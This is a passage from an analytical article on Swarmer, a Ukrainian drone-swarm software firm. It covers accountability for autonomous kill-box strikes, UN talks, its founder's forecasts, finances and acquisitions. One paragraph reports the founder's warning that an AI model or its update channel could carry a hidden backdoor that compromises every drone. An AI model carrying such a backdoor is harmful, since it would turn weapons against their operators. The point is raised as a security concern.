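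But holding an officer responsible is of limited use when the officer doesn't know what the drones will hit. Suppose the officer checks the area carefully and a drone then mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier. The officer did not choose the bus and may have had no reason to expect the error. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, so a criminal court might well acquit. The state would still be responsible for an unlawful attack, but no individual would have answered for it, as Kupriienko's proposal implies someone should. Convicting the officer would punish one person for a fault in software that others wrote and approved.

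Oktenli argues that armies have to deal with this before they use the weapon, because the engineers designing the swarm fix the point at which a human decision enters. International law already requires states to review new weapons, and he wants reviewers to identify where a person exercises judgement in each mode of operation. For Swarmer, the answer would differ between seek and hit, where the operator sees and marks a target, and a kill box, where the officer's judgement ends before the drones have found anything.

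### No pilot, no approval and the international rules

In 2026 Swarmer announced an interceptor that needs no human pilot. It may still need human approval to attack, since a drone can take off, navigate and chase its target without a pilot, then wait for a person to authorise the strike.

Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) describes DroneHunter, an American interceptor made by Fortem that can act independently once a person gives approval. Because many of its users require a human operator to be involved, it does not quite meet the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Under that definition, Swarmer's kill-box mode is an autonomous weapon even though an officer approved the area, while its seek-and-hit mode is not, because the operator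 selects each target.

The Red Cross has urged governments since 2021 to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It would allow others with limits on their targets, where and how long they operate, and their use near civilians, as long as people supervise them and can intervene. Kupriienko's ground example meets some of these conditions, because the area is small and an officer has to say it is free of civilians. But "vehicles" includes civilian vehicles, and nobody can intervene if the drones act completely alone. A kill box for attacking soldiers in a trench would fall under the proposed ban.

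No treaty yet imposes these limits. On 21 November 2026 a UN conference of 128 states agreed to start drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, according to its chair, Julien Thöni, in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported that about 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement left open whether the result would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the outcome as more talks without a firm commitment. Until late 2028 at the earliest, the limits on a Swarmer kill box will come from the existing laws of war, each customer's policy and any rules Swarmer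 builds into its software.

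## What he predicts and what he offers Western armies and investors

### The turning point of spring 2025

Kupriienko made his easiest forecast to check in July 2024, on The Jim Rutt Show. He said Ukraine was still committed to sending millions of simple, cheap drones to the front, but that manufacturers were starting to add computer vision and other AI. He expected an inflection point "probably next spring", meaning spring 2025. The army would then use far fewer drones, each would cost $2,000 to $5,000, and 90 to 95% of them would hit their targets.

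At the time, the cheapest drones cost $300 to $400, and the skilled units Kupriienko worked with hit their targets with 15 to 30% of their drones. He gave no figure for less skilled units. Rutt guessed 5%, and Kupriienko then spoke of 5 or 10% as the rate the new drones would improve on. An army's drone spending per hit is the price of a drone divided by the hit rate.

| Drone and user | Price | Hit rate | Flights per hit | Drone cost per hit |
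|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap drone, skilled unit | $300–400 | 15–30% | 3.3–6.7 | $1,000–2,700 |
| Cheap drone, ordinary unit | $300–400 | 5–10% | 10–20 | $3,000–8,000 |
| Kupriienko's forecast for 2025 | $2,000–5,000 | 90–95% | About 1.1 | $2,100–5,600 |

A skilled unit that switched to the expensive drones would usually pay more per hit, but it would need about 110 flights to make a hundred hits instead of 330 to 670. Each flight occupies a pilot and a ground crew. An ordinary unit would also need fewer flights, and it might save money too.

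The result depends heavily on where the new drone falls in his price range. A $2,000 drone that hits 95% of the time is cheaper per hit than a $400 drone that hits less than 19% of the time. For a $5,000 drone that hits 90% of the time, the threshold is about 7%, and even a mediocre unit might do better than that with $400 drones. These sums leave out explosives and wages. They also combine a price and a hit rate that he gave at different points in the conversation, so some of the drones with the 15 to 30% hit rate may have cost more than $400.

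The turning point Kupriienko predicted did not arrive by his deadline. In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry was planning to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year, three times the number of drones of all kinds that he had expected to reach the front in 2024. There appears to be no public evidence of hit rates near 90% across the front. A few months after the deadline, Kupriienko himself listed target recognition, which his forecast had relied on, among the technologies that were not yet mature.

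Fibre-optic drones gave the army some of the reliability he had predicted, but without using AI or reducing the number of pilots needed. Manufacturers were apparently still releasing new models in late 2026. LB.ua's *Ratel Robotics представила шість нових БпЛА для ударних і розвідувальних завдань* (2026), a Ukrainian report on six new aircraft from the robot maker Ratel, lists an FPV drone named Sparrow OF, presumably short for "optical fibre".

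His warning about Russia has proved more accurate. He said in 2024 that it would be a huge mistake to think the Russians were stupid. He argued that their rigid hierarchy made it hard to spread new ideas, but that once something worked, they could order it in enormous numbers. Russian forces went on to use fibre-optic drones widely before Ukrainian forces did.

### Autonomous drones, hacking and ground robots

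In the same interview, Kupriienko told Rutt he was sure that over the next year or two there would be many fully autonomous drones that needed neither GPS nor a radio link. In his example, a soldier takes a small drone out of a backpack, tells it that there is a tank 250 metres to the south, and releases it. This example is fairly cautious, since the soldier has already found the tank. The prediction has partly come true, as the technology exists but the military mostly doesn't trust it yet.

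Kupriienko thought the easiest way to defeat an army of drones would be to take control of it and turn it against its owner, and he called cybersecurity the next big thing. No public report appears to describe either side doing this to a whole group of drones, and fibre-optic drones are harder to take over because they have no radio link to hijack. Swarmer's own product faces the same danger. He pointed out that the more people contribute to an AI model, the more likely it is that someone has hidden a backdoor in the model or in the system that distributes it. Because Swarmer uses parts from several suppliers, one compromised update could affect every drone. He said this was why Swarmer had picked a chief technology officer with a strong background in security.

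Kupriienko also expected lasers to become important against drones, at as little as 10 cents a shot, and drone makers to respond with protective coatings. Swarmer's own answer to drones in 2026 was an interceptor drone, which fits a separate remark from 2024 that the industry was starting to think about putting anti-drone systems on drones. Rutt, not Kupriienko, guaranteed a battle between two swarms of a hundred drones within a year, but more than two years later the largest group reported in combat is eight drones.

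Kupriienko has also predicted that air and ground robots will fight together. Demand for ground robots has grown. In September 2026 Alex Fink said that sales had risen more than fivefold that year at every company in the sector, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Будуть нові угоди* (2026), though he was announcing the purchase of one of those companies at the time. Fink described the robots as a way to bring drones, and even air-defence equipment, closer to the front, which is more transport than joint combat.

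### Civilian uses

Kupriienko told Rutt he hoped the civilian part of the business would become far larger than the military one, because that would mean the world was back to normal. He thought swarms would be worth using in situations that keep changing, such as a wildfire or an emergency at a stadium. The system could call in more drones, ground robots and even security staff as the situation got worse, and send them away afterwards. He saw little need for swarms in border patrols or power-line inspections, where each drone can follow a route planned in advance.

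In September 2025 he told Scroll.media that Swarmer was taking part in disaster response and public safety tests in Ukraine and abroad. He presented the war as an advantage for this civilian work too, because tests in Ukraine can involve loss of GPS, electronic warfare and enemy drones overhead. A fire service in a country at peace might care more about safety certification and price than about resistance to jamming.

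Swarmer's 2026 deals, by contrast, are mostly for weapons, military robots and air defence, and the civilian business remains a small part of its public plans. One possible exception is an exclusive distribution agreement in Japan with Rakuten, a large Japanese internet and telecommunications group. Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) lists the agreement among Swarmer's main contracts.

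### The pitch

Kupriienko's case to Western armies starts from the shortage of pilots. As aircraft keep getting cheaper, software that lets a few people use many of them is what remains scarce. Soldiers have already used Swarmer's software in combat, and it can run on drones from any manufacturer. Human approval of strikes helps reassure buyers who worry about autonomous weapons.

The claim that hardware gets cheaper is in some tension with his 2024 forecast that the price of a typical drone would rise by at least $1,600. Both can be true if motors and frames get cheaper while manufacturers add computers, sensors and software. A growing share of the price would then go to companies such as Swarmer, so he had an obvious reason to believe the forecast, though he may be right.

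Kupriienko made working with every manufacturer central to his plan. He told Rutt that Swarmer wanted to be "the best building brick for the whole ecosystem" and would use other companies' components wherever it could. Some suppliers refused to sell to Swarmer because their rules forbade any use that could harm people, and some investors would not put money into a company whose product kills. He praised the investment fund D3 as the first serious fund to back Ukrainian defence technology, and for sending people to Kyiv by train before investing.

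He also said in 2024 that Ukraine's defence industry had plenty of engineers and ideas but very few people who knew how to turn those ideas into lasting businesses, and that it needed foreign investors and advisers to supply that experience.

Swarmer may also be able to sell combat experience. RBC-Ukraine has reported a Swarmer deal to use the experience of Ukrainian drones to train AI for the United States. In 2024 Kupriienko was wary of using data directly from combat flights, which he called a grey zone. He said his team recreated battlefield conditions in simulators instead.

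### From D3 to Nasdaq

After the early backing from D3, Swarmer announced a $15 million round in September 2025, which Scroll.media called the largest publicly announced investment in a Ukrainian defence-technology company so far. Broadband Capital Investments, a newcomer to the Ukrainian industry, led the round. Kupriienko said the company had considered a small, quick round that could have closed in May, but chose a larger one despite the extra obligations. He wanted the money mainly to get the system to Ukrainian soldiers faster, and then to expand abroad. His team had been travelling to Japan, Britain, the United States and defence shows across Europe.

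Six months later Swarmer listed on Nasdaq at $5 a share, and the price jumped on the first day. On 13 August 2026 it was $42.99, according to FinancialContent's *Swarmer, Inc* (2026), more than eight times the listing price.

The rise in its share price has helped fund Swarmer. The listing brought in $16.0 to $17.3 million after underwriting costs, according to Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). By 10 August the company had raised another $26.8 million through an equity line, which lets it sell new shares to an investor in instalments. Each sale dilutes existing shareholders, and a fall in the share price would increase the dilution because Swarmer would have to issue more shares to raise the same amount.

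### Revenue and customers

Swarmer had about $310,000 in revenue in 2025 and lost $8.5 million, so investors were not paying for current sales. Even if all 100,000 combat missions it advertises had taken place that year, its revenue would have been about three dollars per mission.

Swarmer's revenue fell to $20,325 in the first quarter of 2026, from $110,704 a year earlier. The company said this was because work for its historically largest customer, in Ukraine, was winding down, and it expected no more revenue from that customer. It reported 57% year-on-year growth in the second quarter, to $216,413, but revenue for the first half of 2026 was still about 5% lower than in the first half of 2025. Swarmer lost $11.8 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025.

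Swarmer's operating expenses rose to $7.46 million in the second quarter from $855,000 a year earlier, and most of the increase was administrative and commercial spending. According to *Ukrainian drone software developer Swarmer increased loss to $7.3 million* (2026), the company spent $1.81 million on research and development and about $5.66 million on administrative and commercial expenses. Some of that is the normal cost of becoming a listed company. Swarmer had $25.3 million in cash at the end of June and raised $17.9 million more over the following six weeks, enough for roughly a year and a half at the second-quarter rate of spending.

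The best evidence for future sales is $16.3 million in signed commitments, more than fifty times Swarmer's 2025 revenue. One contract, with Meta Bureau, is worth almost $2.9 million. On a May earnings call transcribed by MarketBeat, Fink asked investors to consider these commitments when judging the weak quarter. He said revenue arrives later than contracts, as it does at many software companies that work with hardware manufacturers. His explanation is reasonable, but it also means Swarmer depends on other companies building and selling their drones, and the commitments will be more convincing once they start to produce revenue.

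### Partnerships and air defence for hire

Swarmer has partnered with Powerus, an American drone company, for the Pentagon's drone competition. The partnership fits Kupriienko's original plan well because Powerus has its own aircraft and Swarmer can provide the software that coordinates them. Success in the competition would also give Swarmer a reference customer outside Ukraine, which it needs more than another demonstration.

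The air-defence venture Vectus is a bigger departure. Swarmer announced it in August 2026 together with its chairman, Erik Prince, who is best known for founding the private military company Blackwater. Vectus plans to sell air defence as a service to the owners of critical infrastructure, so a power company, for example, could pay for protection without buying and running the equipment itself. David Isenberg, who writes about private military companies, reproduced the company's summary of the terms in *Swarmer Takes 20% Stake in Vectus Air Defense* (2026). According to that summary, Swarmer is a founding partner with a 20% stake and contributes autonomy and air-defence technology.

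Vectus could become a steady customer for Swarmer. But Prince leads Vectus and chairs Swarmer, so he has an interest on both sides of any agreement about what Vectus pays for the technology. Swarmer's other shareholders would want directors with no stake in Vectus to approve the terms.

### Buying a robot maker

In September 2026 Swarmer agreed to buy Ratel Robotics, a Ukrainian maker of ground robots, for up to $224 million. LB.ua, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the deal could be one of the largest acquisitions in Ukraine's unmanned-systems industry.

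By then Kupriienko no longer ran Swarmer. RBC-Ukraine reported that before the deal he had left his post as operational head, presumably the job of global chief executive, but had stayed on the board. It gave no date or reason. Swarmer said his departure did not change its strategy. The public arguments for buying Ratel therefore come from Fink and Prince, and Kupriienko may not share them.

Ratel is in many ways a larger business than Swarmer. secwatch.observer's *Swarmer to acquire Ratel Robotics for up to $224M* (2026), an automated summary of Swarmer's filing, reports that Ratel has $86 million in contracts for 2026, has more than 300 employees and accounts for about 37% of the Ukrainian defence ministry's spending on ground robots. The combined company would have about 500 people. Ratel's founder, Taras Ostapchuk, would remain its chief executive and report to Fink.

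Ratel's owners would receive about $48 million of the $224 million headline price at closing, based on the value of about $38 per Swarmer share that the total implies. The closing payment would be $7.2 million in cash and 1,064,942 Swarmer shares. They would get up to $7.2 million more in cash and 4,422,125 more shares if Ratel meets targets for 2026 to 2028. If Swarmer's shares fell back to their listing price of $5, the whole package would be worth about $42 million.

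Fink said Ratel has no sales department or lobbyists because combat units create the demand themselves. His main argument was that Swarmer could give Ratel sales teams on three continents, staff who handle export and other legal rules, and access to American investors. This is close to the business experience Kupriienko had said Ukrainian engineers lacked. Fink also said extra working capital could help Ratel fill Ukrainian army orders faster. Prince argued that a more diversified supply chain would make Ukraine's defence industry more resilient, since it would depend less on production inside the country.

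A ground robot that carried drones to the front could also remove some of the manual work that Kupriienko sees as the main limit on scale.

The deal is harder to reconcile with Swarmer's offer of software for any maker's drone. In November 2026 Swarmer said it intended to sell complete systems directly, as well as autonomy software. Ratel's six new aircraft, which include strike and reconnaissance drones as well as FPVs, would also put Swarmer in competition with the manufacturers it wants as customers. A drone maker has to share technical details with Swarmer to install its software, and may hesitate if Swarmer also owns a rival. The conflict is manageable, since Google makes its own phones and still supplies Android to other manufacturers. But those manufacturers had few good alternatives to Android, whereas drone makers can use Auterion or write their own software.

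Swarmer has also tried a cheaper way of acquiring technology. On 18 November LB.ua reported that Swarmer had bought some intellectual property from Vataga Drone, a Ukrainian maker of FPV and interceptor drones, for cash and shares. Vataga remains an independent manufacturer, so Swarmer gets the technology without taking on a factory. Fink said in September that Swarmer was talking to several other possible targets and was open to minority stakes, full takeovers, joint ventures or licences.

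The Ratel purchase was still pending in November. Swarmer expected it to close by the end of 2026, but first needed its shareholders to approve the new shares and the Ukrainian competition authority to approve the deal.
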